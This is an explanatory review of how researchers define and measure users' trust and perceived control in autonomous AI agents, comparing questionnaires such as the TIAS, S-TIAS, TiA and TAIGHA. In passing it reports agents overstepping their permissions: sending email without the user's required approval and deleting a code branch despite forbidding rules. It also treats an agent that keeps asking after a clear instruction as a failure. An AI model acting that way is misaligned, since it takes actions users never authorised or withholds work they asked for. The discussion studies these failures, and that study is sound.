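# Perceived control and trust in autonomous AI assistants: how they are measured and whether short interactions change them

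## What do trust and perceived control mean when an assistant acts on its own?

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions, such as sending email or running code, as well as answer questions. Examples include OpenAI's Operator, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer. Researchers use "trust" to mean, roughly, a user's belief that an agent will serve their goals, and "perceived control" to mean the user's belief that they can direct, correct or stop it. Research on trust in machines predates AI agents and developed through studies of autopilots, ships and factories. Research on perceived control comes from psychology, including work on stress. Experimenters have now applied both ideas to AI agents, usually in a single session of ten minutes to an hour. Ordinary users may keep an agent for months, so it is important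 to know which of their attitudes can change within an hour.

Suppose a tenant's boiler breaks and she tells her AI agent to sort it out with the landlord. The agent reads her lease and old messages, drafts an email citing the repair clause, and sends it. The email is accurate and polite. She finds it in her sent folder twenty minutes later and winces, because she was about to ask the same landlord for a lower rent and would have phoned first. Whether she trusted the agent and whether she was in control of it depend on distinctions that people don't usually make in everyday speech.

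### Trust and its grounds

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives an influential definition from the study of workplaces. Trust is one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions because it expects the other to do something important to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. A tenant who reads every draft her assistant writes before it goes out has taken very little risk, and Mayer and colleagues would count her checking as evidence against trusting behaviour.

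Mayer and colleagues name three qualities that make someone seem trustworthy. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is keeping to principles which that person finds acceptable. These qualities lead to trust but are distinct from it, and an agent can easily show one without the others. The boiler email shows plenty of ability, but its problem is closer to one of integrity, since the agent broke the tenant's rule ("ask me before you write to people in my name"). Benevolence is harder to apply to software, because Mayer and colleagues wrote their definition for a party that the trusting person sees as acting with a will of its own. Still, a user who doubts that software has goodwill can wonder whether it serves her or the company that built it.

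Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from predictability with the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Employees can predict what the boss will do, but they don't trust the boss enough to bring bad news. An agent that sends every email without asking is just as predictable, but that alone doesn't give users a reason to trust it.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, adapted these ideas to machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They replace the three human qualities with three kinds of information about a machine. Performance, which corresponds to ability, is what the machine does and how reliably. Process, which corresponds to integrity, is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose, which corresponds to benevolence,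 is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. Purpose concerns the designers' intent, so it doesn't require software to have goodwill. I think the match between integrity and process fits agents less well if "process" means only the suitability of an algorithm. The tenant's complaint is about permission, not about how the agent composed her email.

The two definitions also place trust at different stages before action. Lee and See borrow a chain from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour when circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in their scheme, whereas "willingness" in Mayer's sense is closer to an intention. According to Mayer and colleagues, a person takes a risk if, and only if, their trust exceeds the risk they perceive. They therefore insist that the question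 "Do you trust them?" needs the follow-up "trust them to do what?" For example, the same amount of trust can be enough to let an agent email a plumber but too little to let it email an employer.

### Trustworthiness, calibration and reliance

A user places trust in an agent, and the agent's trustworthiness is how well it actually serves the user's goals. Calibration is how closely the two match. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They illustrate overtrust with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in while a faulty navigation system took it off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. In paper mills, operators who distrusted automated controllers rejected them and lost much of the benefit.

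Calibration can also fail in finer ways. Trust has poor resolution when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. It has low functional specificity when a person holds one opinion of the whole system instead of separate opinions of its parts. Functional specificity may be the hardest requirement to meet for a general-purpose agent. The tenant would do well to trust the agent's drafting a lot and its timing very little, but she first has to learn that these are separate functions.

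Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an agent's output or leaving a task to it, for whatever reason. Lee and See list several factors besides trust that affect reliance, including workload, confidence in one's own skill, and the effort of switching the automation on. A person may trust a system but have no time to engage it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may also have to use a system they think little of. So researchers who infer trust from actions (behavioural trust) and those who ask about it in a questionnaire (stated trust) may be measuring different things.

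People can also rely on an agent often without relying on it appropriately. Appropriate reliance means relying on the agent when it is right and not when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis stress that appropriate reliance requires telling right advice from wrong. Someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will get good results without having shown any ability to catch its errors.

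### Which kind of trust can move within an hour

Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also titled *Trust in automation*, examined 127 experiments, from 101 papers, in which people used an automated system to reach a goal. They sorted the reasons trust varies into three layers of trust: dispositional, situational and learned.

Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes it as a stable trait that exists before any contact with the system and varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust is specific to one situation at one time, and depends on things like the user's self-confidence and the conditions around the task. The tenant might let her agent write to the landlord in a quiet month but refuse in the middle of a dispute. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. *More Than a Feeling* (Miller,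 Kraus and colleagues, 2021), an experiment with a household robot, divides learned trust into two types. Initial learned trust draws on what people have heard or know before they interact with the system, and dynamic learned trust changes as they interact with it.

A short session is most likely to change dynamic learned trust. It is unlikely to change dispositional trust, which can still shift over a lifetime because, in the framework that Miller and colleagues use, it develops partly from a person's whole history with technology. Initial learned trust forms before the session, so an experimenter can influence it only beforehand, for instance by describing the agent.

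Situational trust makes learning hard to measure because it can rise and fall several times in half an hour as the task changes. Participants who report less trust after an email task than after a file search may have learned something about the agent. They may instead regard email as riskier and return to their earlier rating at the next file search, so a single drop in trust is not enough to show learning.

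Trust formed in one session may be fragile. Mayer and colleagues propose that benevolence matters more as a relationship goes on, because people need repeated dealings to judge it. A new user mostly sees how well the assistant performs. Lee and See cite work suggesting that trust can be volatile when it has only one basis and is steadier when it has several. None of this work was about AI agents, so the fragility is a prediction that still needs testing.

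### Perceived control and its neighbours

"Control" has even more meanings than "trust". *A Guide to Constructs of Control* (Skinner, 1996) analysed more than 100 terms for it and distinguished objective control, subjective control and experiences of control. Actual control is objective control, meaning what the user can direct, correct or stop. Perceived control is the user's belief about how much actual control they have.

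People can believe they have different kinds of control. The psychologist James Averill distinguished three types in 1973 and later summarised them in *This Week's Citation Classic* (Averill, 1983). Behavioural control is direct action on the environment, cognitive control reduces uncertainty about events, and decisional control is a choice among courses of action. In an email agent, these would correspond to a stop button, a display of what the agent is about to do, and a choice between two drafts. According to Averill's summary, each type sometimes lowered stress, sometimes raised it and sometimes had no effect, so designers can't assume that more control is better.

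*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines being in control more broadly, as the ability to set goals and reliably reach them. By that definition, the tenant kept control of the repair but lost some control of the rent negotiation, a goal she had never mentioned to the agent.

Having a choice does not by itself give a person control. *Perceived Control in Multiple Option Scenarios* (Cramer, Nickels and DeBlock, 2023) reports an experiment in which almost 500 undergraduates chose among two to five options, each standing for an unknown length of time, hoping to get a short one. The lengths differed in some versions of the experiment but were identical in others, where the choice had no effect.

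Users of coding agents face a less artificial version of the problem. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of publicly reported incidents, examines the boundary that people rely on when they let an agent proceed without asking again. That boundary combines sandbox rules, which are enforced by code (a sandbox is a sealed-off area in which a program can run), written instructions such as "show me the list first, then delete", which the model may not follow, and the agent's past good behaviour, which doesn't guarantee how it will act next. Within one session people treat all of these as a single boundary, so they feel in control at points where nothing would stop the agent. Even a setting meant as a hard limit can fail. In one incident, an agent deleted a branch (a separate line of work in a code project) despite rules that listed forbidden actions.

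People can also have more control than they feel they have. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, had people use an agent built on a large language model (LLM) that spoke for them in a group chat. Some got an approval prompt, a request for permission before the agent acts, for every message. Others got one only when a message seemed to contain sensitive information. The second group reported feeling more in control, although they were asked to approve fewer messages.

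In that study, Zhang and colleagues varied agent autonomy, meaning how far an agent acts without a person's approval or instruction. This differs from the user's own autonomy, which means deciding for oneself what to pursue and what to hand over. A person can exercise that autonomy by giving control away, for example by hiring an accountant. These terms are used loosely. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use "human autonomy" to mean perceived control together with effective oversight.

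The sense of agency is a separate concept. It is the experience of causing an action and its outcome oneself, so it concerns authorship more than power to intervene, and psychologists have their own ways to measure it. One participant in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), a study of creative tools, felt no ownership of any AI output, and mentioned a logo in one image as a reminder of the real artists whose work had trained the model. Better editing controls might not have given this participant a feeling of ownership.

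Small changes to the boiler email are enough to pull all these concepts apart.

| Present | Missing | The tenant's situation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Reliance | She expects the agent to write a good email, but a phone call is quicker. |
| Reliance | Trust | She doubts the agent, but she has a broken wrist and cannot type. |
| Trust | Perceived control | She is sure the agent will treat the landlord well and has no idea how to stop it. |
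| Perceived control | Trust | She thinks the agent careless with facts and is confident she can catch every email. |
| Perceived control | Actual control | She has told the agent to show her all drafts, and no code enforces the instruction. |
| Actual control | Perceived control | The program holds each email for a minute so that she can cancel it, and she has not noticed. |
| Perceived control | Sense of agency | She could have changed any word before she approved the draft, yet feels that the agent wrote to the landlord. |
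| Sense of agency | Perceived control | She dictated every sentence and feels the email is hers, but believes she could not have corrected or stopped it once she began. |
| User's autonomy | Actual control | She freely hands over her inbox for a week and gives up any means of stepping in. |
| Agent autonomy | Trustworthiness | The agent sends emails without asking and gets the repair clause wrong. |

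### Whether the agent should have acted at all

If the tenant had asked a chatbot for advice, it might have suggested the same email, but she would have read it, remembered the rent, and phoned instead. When an assistant only gives advice, the user can catch a bad or badly timed suggestion before it affects anyone else. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) uses "assistive trust" for cases where the human remains the main decision-maker and "delegated trust" for cases where the agent is responsible for changing code or running tools, which call for stronger oversight.

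When an assistant only gives advice, the user has to judge whether its output is right. When it acts on its own, the user also has to judge whether it should have acted at all. Users can rate the assistant's work as good and still object that it went ahead. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) calls this reaction delegation regret.

Research on automation has dealt with action from the start, because autopilots have always acted. But an autopilot has a narrow job, and its designers settle most of its permissions long before take-off. A general-purpose agent can search files, write to strangers and spend money in the same afternoon, and its user has often never said which of these she would allow. If she objects to what it did, the standard concepts don't cover her complaint very well. Appropriate reliance, as researchers define it for advice, depends on whether an output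 is right or wrong, so it doesn't account for a correct email sent too early.

To study permission separately, an experimenter has to hold the quality of the work constant. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes a design in which participants read four simulated week-long records of an agent doing chores such as grocery shopping, with correct outcomes in all four. In one record, the agent respects the user's wishes about when to step in. In another, it acts without the approval the user required. In a third, it keeps making suggestions although the user told it to go ahead. The remaining record mixes respect and disregard for the user's wishes. Participants rate their trust in the agent, and how fitting its degree of intervention was, after days 2, 4 and 7 of the simulated week. The design also treats excessive caution as a failure, which seems right because an agent that keeps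 asking after a clear instruction has misjudged what its user authorised.

### Terms for reading the experiments

A Likert item is a single question or statement that people answer on a short ordered scale, such as 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). A between-subjects design gives each participant only one version of the agent and compares groups, as Zhang and colleagues did with 450 people across nine versions. A within-subjects design gives every participant all the versions and compares each person's answers across them, as in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, where everyone reads all four records. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two measures rise and fall together, where 0 means no straight-line relationship.

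*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) reports that people were more satisfied with chatbots than they felt in control of them, with a standardised effect size (d) of 0.72. The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Trust explained little of the gap between satisfaction and control. The paper suggests that the gap arises because users can correct a chatbot but cannot count on the correction to last.

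## Which questionnaires measure trust in an AI system, and how well do they work?

Researchers usually measure trust in AI systems with questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI do so. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath and colleagues, 2025) mentions a review that counted 30 scales for trust in technology, besides many single questions researchers had written themselves. The most popular scale is the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale (TIAS), which dates from 2000. It separates good systems from bad ones very well, but it is much less clear how well its scores predict what people do. It also long predates AI agents that can take actions, such as sending an email, without asking the user.

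### How researchers validate a scale

A scale is a set of items whose ratings researchers combine into a score. Researchers can't observe trust directly, so they have to show that the score reflects trust and not something else, such as a positive view of technology in general. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) took most of the usual steps to show this in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*.

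GPT-4.1, an LLM, wrote 60 candidate questionnaire items from two definitions: trust is willingness to follow an AI's health advice because one expects it to help, and distrust is avoiding the advice because one expects harm. Software removed near-duplicates and items that did not group consistently, which left 28. Ten experts then rated how relevant each item was, after which ten items remained, and 30 laypeople checked that these were clear. The ten include "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice" and "I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks."

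*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes a scale developed from 63 items in older questionnaires, with 12 interviews and two focus groups to find what those questionnaires had missed. The 14 items in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) came from theory and covered five topics, including competence, benevolence and integrity. In a pilot, people's answers suggested three underlying dimensions.

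Factor analysis finds such dimensions from the correlations between items. If people who call a system reliable also tend to call it dependable, a single underlying variable, called a factor, may explain both answers. Exploratory factor analysis estimates the number of factors from the data. Confirmatory factor analysis starts from a proposed structure and measures how closely the correlations it implies match the observed ones. Kopka and colleagues tested their structure on 385 British adults. Each read a description of someone's symptoms, chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, read an AI's advice, chose again, and filled in the scale. Two factors, trust and distrust, fitted the answers better than one, although the two correlated at −0.84.

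Internal consistency is the degree to which the items in a scale produce similar answers. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, where *k* is the number of items and a variance is a standard deviation squared:

α = [*k* / (*k* − 1)] × [1 − (sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)]

If people answer the items independently, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. If the answers rise and fall together, the total varies far more and alpha approaches 1. When all items have equal variances, the formula reduces to α = *k·r* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*], where *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between them. The five trust items of TAIGHA correlate at 0.75 on average, so alpha should be 3.75 / 4, or 0.94, which is the value Kopka and colleagues report.

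A high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures only one thing. For example, a 12-item questionnaire could have two sets of six items, where items correlate at 0.7 within each set and not at all between the sets. The average correlation over all pairs would be about 0.32, which still gives an alpha of 0.85.

A questionnaire can produce consistent answers while measuring the wrong thing, so researchers test validity separately. Convergent validity means that scores correlate with measures of related things. TAIGHA's trust score correlates at 0.67 with the TIAS. Scores should also correlate only weakly with measures of unrelated things, and TAIGHA's trust score correlates at only 0.13 with people's belief in their own competence. Predictive validity means that scores predict an outcome, such as whether people take the advice. Sensitivity to manipulation means that scores change when an experimenter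 makes the system better or worse. Kopka and colleagues did not vary the quality of the advice, so their study doesn't test this sensitivity.

### Where the TIAS came from

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) argued in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* that earlier questionnaires were based on their makers' theories, and set out to build the TIAS from data. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged which of 138 words were related to trust and added words of their own, which produced a list of 96. Another 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust, either between people, in automated systems or in general. Finally, 30 people compared 30 of the words in all 435 possible pairs, rating how similar the two words in each pair were.

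Jian and colleagues then used cluster analysis, which groups words that people judge alike, and wrote items to match the groups. "Deception", "lie", "phony" and four similar words became "The system is deceptive." "Sneaky" and "steal" became "The system behaves in an underhanded manner." The resulting questionnaire has five items about distrust and seven about trust, and people rate each one from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

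Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension because the more closely people related a word to trust, the less closely others related it to distrust (the correlation was −0.95 for automated systems). Researchers who follow this view reverse the five distrust ratings, so that 7 becomes 1, and average all 12 items into a trust score.

However, that correlation was calculated across words, so it shows only that people associate "loyalty" with trust and "cheat" with distrust. It doesn't rule out both trusting and distrusting a particular machine, just as many people both love and hate a brother even though the words are opposites.

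None of the participants had to use or watch an automated system. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, credited the scale with meeting only six of 13 criteria for sound development. They note that the original paper contains no definition of trust and no test of reliability or validity. They could not tell whether anyone had tried out the finished statements or only the words they were based on.

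Researchers still used the scale widely. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (2019), Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues examined whether the questionnaire itself biases people's answers. They warned that such a bias could have widespread effects, because at least 100 reports had used the scale unaltered.

### One score or two?

Scharowski and colleagues ran the largest test of the TIAS with AI systems. They preregistered it, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collected data. Each of 1,485 American adults watched two short videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, and filled in the TIAS after each. One system behaved well and the other badly. The bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the bad chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000.

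Scharowski and colleagues compared a one-factor model with a two-factor model on three measures of fit. RMSEA and SRMR measure how poorly a model fits the data, and the researchers wanted an RMSEA below 0.06 and an SRMR no higher than 0.08. CFI measures how much better a model fits than one in which no items are related, and they wanted at least 0.95. The one-factor model missed all three thresholds, with an RMSEA of 0.157, an SRMR of 0.085 and a CFI of 0.887. The two-factor model met the thresholds for SRMR (0.051) and CFI (0.952), but its RMSEA was still too high at 0.103. It therefore fit the answers clearly better than the one-factor model, but not perfectly.

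Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70 across all responses. This overstates how opposed the two are, because the responses cover both good and bad systems, and a bad system both lowers trust and raises distrust. The group averages and spreads that Scharowski and colleagues report imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video.

A single score can lose information about a person's trust, as two invented examples show. One is the tenant whose agent emailed her landlord about the boiler without asking. She approves of its work but not its conduct. The other is her neighbour, who installed the same agent yesterday and has barely used it.

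| TIAS item | Tenant | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The system is deceptive | 3 | 1 |
| 2. The system behaves in an underhanded manner | 5 | 1 |
| 3. I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output | 6 | 2 |
| 4. I am wary of the system | 6 | 2 |
| 5. The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome | 5 | 1 |
| 6. I am confident in the system | 5 | 2 |
| 7. The system provides security | 4 | 2 |
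| 8. The system has integrity | 3 | 3 |
| 9. The system is dependable | 5 | 2 |
| 10. The system is reliable | 6 | 3 |
| 11. I can trust the system | 4 | 2 |
| 12. I am familiar with the system | 6 | 1 |
| **Single score (items 1–5 reversed)** | **4.0** | **4.0** |
| **Distrust (items 1–5)** | **5.0** | **1.4** |
| **Trust (items 6–12)** | **4.7** | **2.1** |

On the single score, the tenant and her neighbour are both exactly at the midpoint. The separate trust and distrust scores show that the tenant has strong reasons both for and against the agent, while her neighbour has hardly any opinion yet. The tenant wants the agent to ask before it sends, and the neighbour needs more experience with it. Scharowski and colleagues suggest that high trust combined with high distrust may be the best state for a user of a general-purpose system, if the user trusts and distrusts it on the right tasks.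 Their example is someone who lets a chatbot write poems but checks every scientific reference it gives.

A serious alternative explanation for the two factors is the wording of the items. All five distrust items are negative statements and all seven trust items are positive. Some people misread or skim past negative statements, and that alone can produce two factors. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think theory supports a real distinction. They also found that trust correlated at 0.41 with positive feelings, while distrust correlated with them at only −0.17. If distrust were simply the opposite of trust, the two correlations should be about the same size. A better test would add negatively worded trust items, such as "I have no confidence in the system", and check whether they group with the trust items or the distrust items.

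The two factors also appear when people work with a machine instead of watching a video. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, pooled 503 completed questionnaires from six US Army experiments in which people and a software agent searched for targets together. Before the analysis, they excluded "contradictory" questionnaires, in which someone had given mostly the same rating to the trust and distrust items. They still found two factors, even though this rule would remove people with both high trust and high distrust, who are the best evidence for two dimensions.

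Scoring trust and distrust separately can make a change harder to detect. Wright and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 20 people worked with four versions of an agent. On the single score, trust was significantly lower when participants had to fill in the agent's missing reasoning than when the agent filled it in. On separate scores, the fall in trust (from 5.16 to 4.50) narrowly missed significance and the rise in distrust (from 2.14 to 2.55) was not significant. Both changes were in the expected direction, and the single score combined them. With so few participants, both results are weak evidence. Researchers can calculate both versions from the same answers, so it is sensible to report trust and distrust separately and add the single score only for comparison with older studies.

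Item 12, about familiarity, is a problem under either method. Wright and colleagues found that it fit the other items worst in their data, and they suggest rewording or even dropping it. The problem is especially serious in studies that follow users over time, because a person whose familiarity rating rises from 1 to 7 over a month gains almost 0.9 points on the trust score without trusting the agent any more than before.

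### What vignettes can and cannot validate

McGrath and colleagues ran four studies of the TIAS with American adults recruited online. Participants read a short description of someone using an AI system, rather than using one themselves, then rated their trust in the system and said whether they would follow its recommendation.

In Study 1, 270 people read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant that helps choose a mobile phone plan, or an app that diagnoses illness, each described as performing either well or badly. People trusted the systems that performed well more, with an effect size (*d*) of 1.6 for the car and 1.9 for each of the other two. Study 2, with another 270 people, replaced the medical app with a flight-booking app and varied integrity instead of performance. McGrath and colleagues describe integrity as operating fairly and in line with the user's goals. The effect sizes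 were 1.61 for the car, 2.48 for the virtual assistant and 1.5 for the booking app. The questionnaire's internal consistency (alpha) was 0.94 in both studies.

These effects are about two to three times the conventional threshold for a large effect. They show that TIAS scores reflect a difference in quality when a vignette describes it explicitly. A slight decline in an agent's quality over two weeks would be much harder for a user to notice, and vignettes can't show whether the scale would detect it.

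McGrath and colleagues also used TIAS scores to predict intentions. In Study 2, age, gender, education, general tendencies to trust people and machines, and the version of the vignette each person had read together explained between 30% and 55% of the variance in intentions. Adding the TIAS score raised this to above 70% for every system, as it did in Study 1.

Intentions reported on the same form as trust ratings are weak evidence about behaviour, so this result doesn't establish strong predictive validity. Participants rated "I can trust the system" and, moments later, "I would follow the system's recommendation", using seven-point scales for the same imaginary events. The two statements mean nearly the same thing, and people who tend to give high ratings or want to seem consistent will answer both similarly. Following the recommendation also cost nothing, since there was no phone plan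 to pay for. McGrath and colleagues say that people don't always act on their intentions and call for tests with actual behaviour.

Kopka and colleagues compared TIAS scores with whether people followed an AI's advice about a fictional patient. Among the 146 people whose first choice differed from the advice, the scores correlated at 0.24 with switching to it, which corresponds to about 6% of the variance. This is only roughly comparable with the 70% in McGrath and colleagues' study, because the designs differ and that study's model had several predictors.

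### Three items instead of twelve

Twelve items are a lot to answer in the middle of a task, so most researchers give the TIAS only at the end. For anyone who wants to measure trust repeatedly, McGrath and colleagues made a short form, the S-TIAS. They compared all 12 items on how strongly each correlated with the rest of the scale and with intentions, and on how alpha and the average correlation between items changed without it. Three items did best most often:

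- I am confident in the AI assistant.
- The AI assistant is reliable.
- I can trust the AI assistant.

Study 3 (182 people) and Study 4 (180 people) tested the short form on the phone-plan assistant. One study varied the assistant's performance (good or bad) and the other its integrity (high or low). Half the participants completed the full scale (TIAS) and half the short form (S-TIAS), and both versions detected both differences. In Study 3, the standardised weight of trust in predicting intentions was 0.75 for the short form and 0.83 for the full scale. In Study 4, the short form predicted them slightly better than the full scale. The short form predicted intentions well in part because McGrath and colleagues had used correlation with intentions as one criterion for choosing its items.

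The S-TIAS had an alpha of 0.97 in both studies. With only three items, that implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between them, so they are nearly the same question asked three times. The score is therefore consistent but measures something very narrow. The scale also avoids the dispute over one or two factors, because all three items come from the trust side. The tenant would score 5.0 on the S-TIAS, which is above the midpoint, and the score would not show that she distrusts the agent.

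### Scales with more dimensions, and one with a narrower subject

Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire (TiA), from 2019, is a different instrument despite its name. It has 19 items in six subscales:

- Reliability and competence (six items), such as "The system works reliably."
- Understanding and predictability (four items), such as "The system state was always clear to me."
- Propensity to trust (three items), such as "Automated systems generally work well."
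- Intention of developers (two items), such as "The developers take my well-being seriously."
- Familiarity (two items), such as "I have already used similar systems."
- Trust in automation (two items), "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system."

The TiA is useful because it measures trust separately from the reasons for it, so a researcher can see whether trust fell because the system made mistakes or because people couldn't follow what it was doing. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* page, it meets eight of the 13 criteria, including a definition of trust and tests of reliability and validity. The reviewers found no test of its factor structure on new data, and they note that two items were added after the analysis.

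The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), by psychologists Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle, covers moral qualities more fully. People rate how well adjectives such as "reliable", "capable", "sincere" and "ethical" describe a robot or other machine. The first version has 16 items in four subscales named after those adjectives, two about capacity and two about morality. The second has 20 items in five subscales, including one for benevolence. Raters can also answer "does not fit", which is useful if they think it makes no sense to call software sincere.

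More subscales are only useful if people distinguish between them. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports a test of another questionnaire, the 11-item Trust in AI Scale, which draws on the three qualities that Mayer and colleagues name. Benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, so they were merged into one dimension. People may not separate an AI system's goodwill from its principles, at least when they know little about it.

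Unlike the MDMT, TAIGHA has few dimensions and covers only health advice. Kopka and colleagues argue that an item such as "The system behaves in an underhanded manner" makes little sense to someone who has just read advice about a sore throat. In their study, TAIGHA's trust score correlated at 0.35 with taking the advice, compared with 0.24 for the TIAS. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.20 to 0.49 and 0.09 to 0.39, overlap a great deal, so the advantage is plausible but unproven. TAIGHA's scores mean nothing outside health advice, so researchers could not use it to compare a health chatbot with an email agent.

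| Scale | Items | Dimensions | Evidence | Repeated use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIAS | 12 | One as designed; later tests favour two, trust and distrust | Large effects of system quality; strong link to intentions, weak link to taking advice | Slow, and the familiarity item rises with use |
| S-TIAS | 3 | Trust only | Detects differences in performance and integrity in vignettes; no test against behaviour by McGrath and colleagues | Good, but misses distrust |
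| TiA | 19 | Six, including trust itself | Reliability and validity tests in the original paper; no check of its structure on new data there | Long; familiarity and propensity need asking only once |
| MDMT | 16 or 20 | Four or five, covering capacity and morality | Separates moral from practical trust in principle; similar distinctions have collapsed in another AI scale | Quick adjectives, but many of them |
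| TAIGHA | 10 | Trust and distrust | Alpha of 0.94 and 0.93; modest link to taking advice | After each piece of health advice |
| TAIGHA-S | 4 | Trust and distrust | Correlates at 0.96 with the full scale | Good, within health advice |

### What rewording costs

Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the items of the trust questionnaires they borrow. They made only a small change themselves, replacing "the system" with "the AI". In their group-chat experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed all 12 TIAS items to refer to "this AI agent".

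Some rewording of questionnaire items is hard to avoid, because "the system" could mean the agent, the app around it, or the company that runs both, and a user may trust one more than another. But the term used for a technology affects how people judge it, so evidence about the original items doesn't necessarily apply to the new ones. Scharowski and colleagues say that researchers should check a scale again after any change, but seldom do. They recommend that researchers whose samples are too small for this share their data so that others can pool it.

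Rewording a questionnaire causes the most problems when the wording differs between measurements being compared. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), a study of a chatbot with an adjustable personality, used a slightly modified TiA to measure trust in AI in general beforehand and the original TiA to measure trust in the chatbot afterwards. Any difference between the two scores could come from using the chatbot, from the change in wording, or from rating the chatbot instead of AI in general.

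### Can these scales detect an agent that oversteps?

Pochampally and colleagues observe that most research on trust in AI concerns systems that recommend or inform, and the questionnaires have the same slant. "The system is reliable" is clear when the system is a machine with one fixed job, but the tenant could agree because her agent writes accurate emails or disagree because it ignores her rule about asking first. Item 3 of the TIAS covers "intent, action, or output" in a single rating, so she can't report being suspicious of the action but happy with the output. "Underhanded" suggests concealment, so it doesn't fit an agent that left the email in plain view in her sent folder. The TiA has an item about how hard it is to tell what the system will do next, but an agent that always sends without asking is easy to predict.

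The questionnaires lack an item about authority, such as "The agent does only what I have allowed it to do." Akyurt (2026), in *Trust Measurement in Human-Technology Interaction*, sorted 263 items from 63 recent studies into performance, benevolence, integrity and overall trust. Items about permission would have to go under integrity, along with fairness and honesty. Measures of users' skill have a similar gap. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, reviewed 24 publications and found no validated test of whether a person can set an agent's scope and permissions, recover from its errors and check its work.

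Scores on the existing scales may still fall when an agent oversteps. In Study 4 of McGrath and colleagues, S-TIAS scores were lower for the assistant with low integrity, although none of the three items mentions integrity. People seem to give "I can trust the AI assistant" a lower rating when anything about the assistant bothers them. A general item like this would be enough for an experiment like the one in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, where only the agent's respect for permission varies. Using a full scale there would also show which items' scores change when the agent oversteps. In ordinary use, the quality of the agent's work and its respect for permission vary together, so a low score could mean that the agent wrote a bad email or that it sent one the user didn't want sent.

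## How is the feeling of being in control measured?

No questionnaire for perceived control is as widely used as the TIAS is for trust. Researchers who study AI agents often write a few items themselves, or adapt some from work on another subject, and report the result as "control". Two studies' findings about control can therefore seem to conflict when the studies only measured different things.

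### One name, many questions

*Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) tested SpotMe, an assistant that offers unprompted help while people explore a data dashboard, and used one item about control over how the assistant took part. *Who Thinks First?* (2026), an experiment on writing essays with AI help, used one item about control over the writing. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), in which people prepared for a negotiation, combined three items into a score for "decision agency". *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) used four items for control over a content feed and three for sense of agency. The group-chat experiment by Zhang and colleagues used items about control over personal information.

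| Study | Name of the measure | Sample item | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* | None (single item) | "I felt in control of how SpotMe participated during my dashboard exploration" | The assistant's behaviour |
| *Who Thinks First?* | Process control | "I felt in control during the writing process" | The user's own work |
| *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* | Decision agency | Whether people could use, revise or ignore suggestions (paraphrased) | What happens to the AI's output |
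| *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* | Perceived control | "I could change direction at any time" | The course of browsing |
| *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* | Sense of agency | "I had influence over the recommendations" | The system's choices |
| Zhang and colleagues | Perceived control | "I believe I can control my personal information provided to this AI agent" | Personal data |

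The tenant whose agent emailed her landlord could rate the first item low, because the agent acted before she knew about it, and the last item high, because she had chosen which of her messages it could read.

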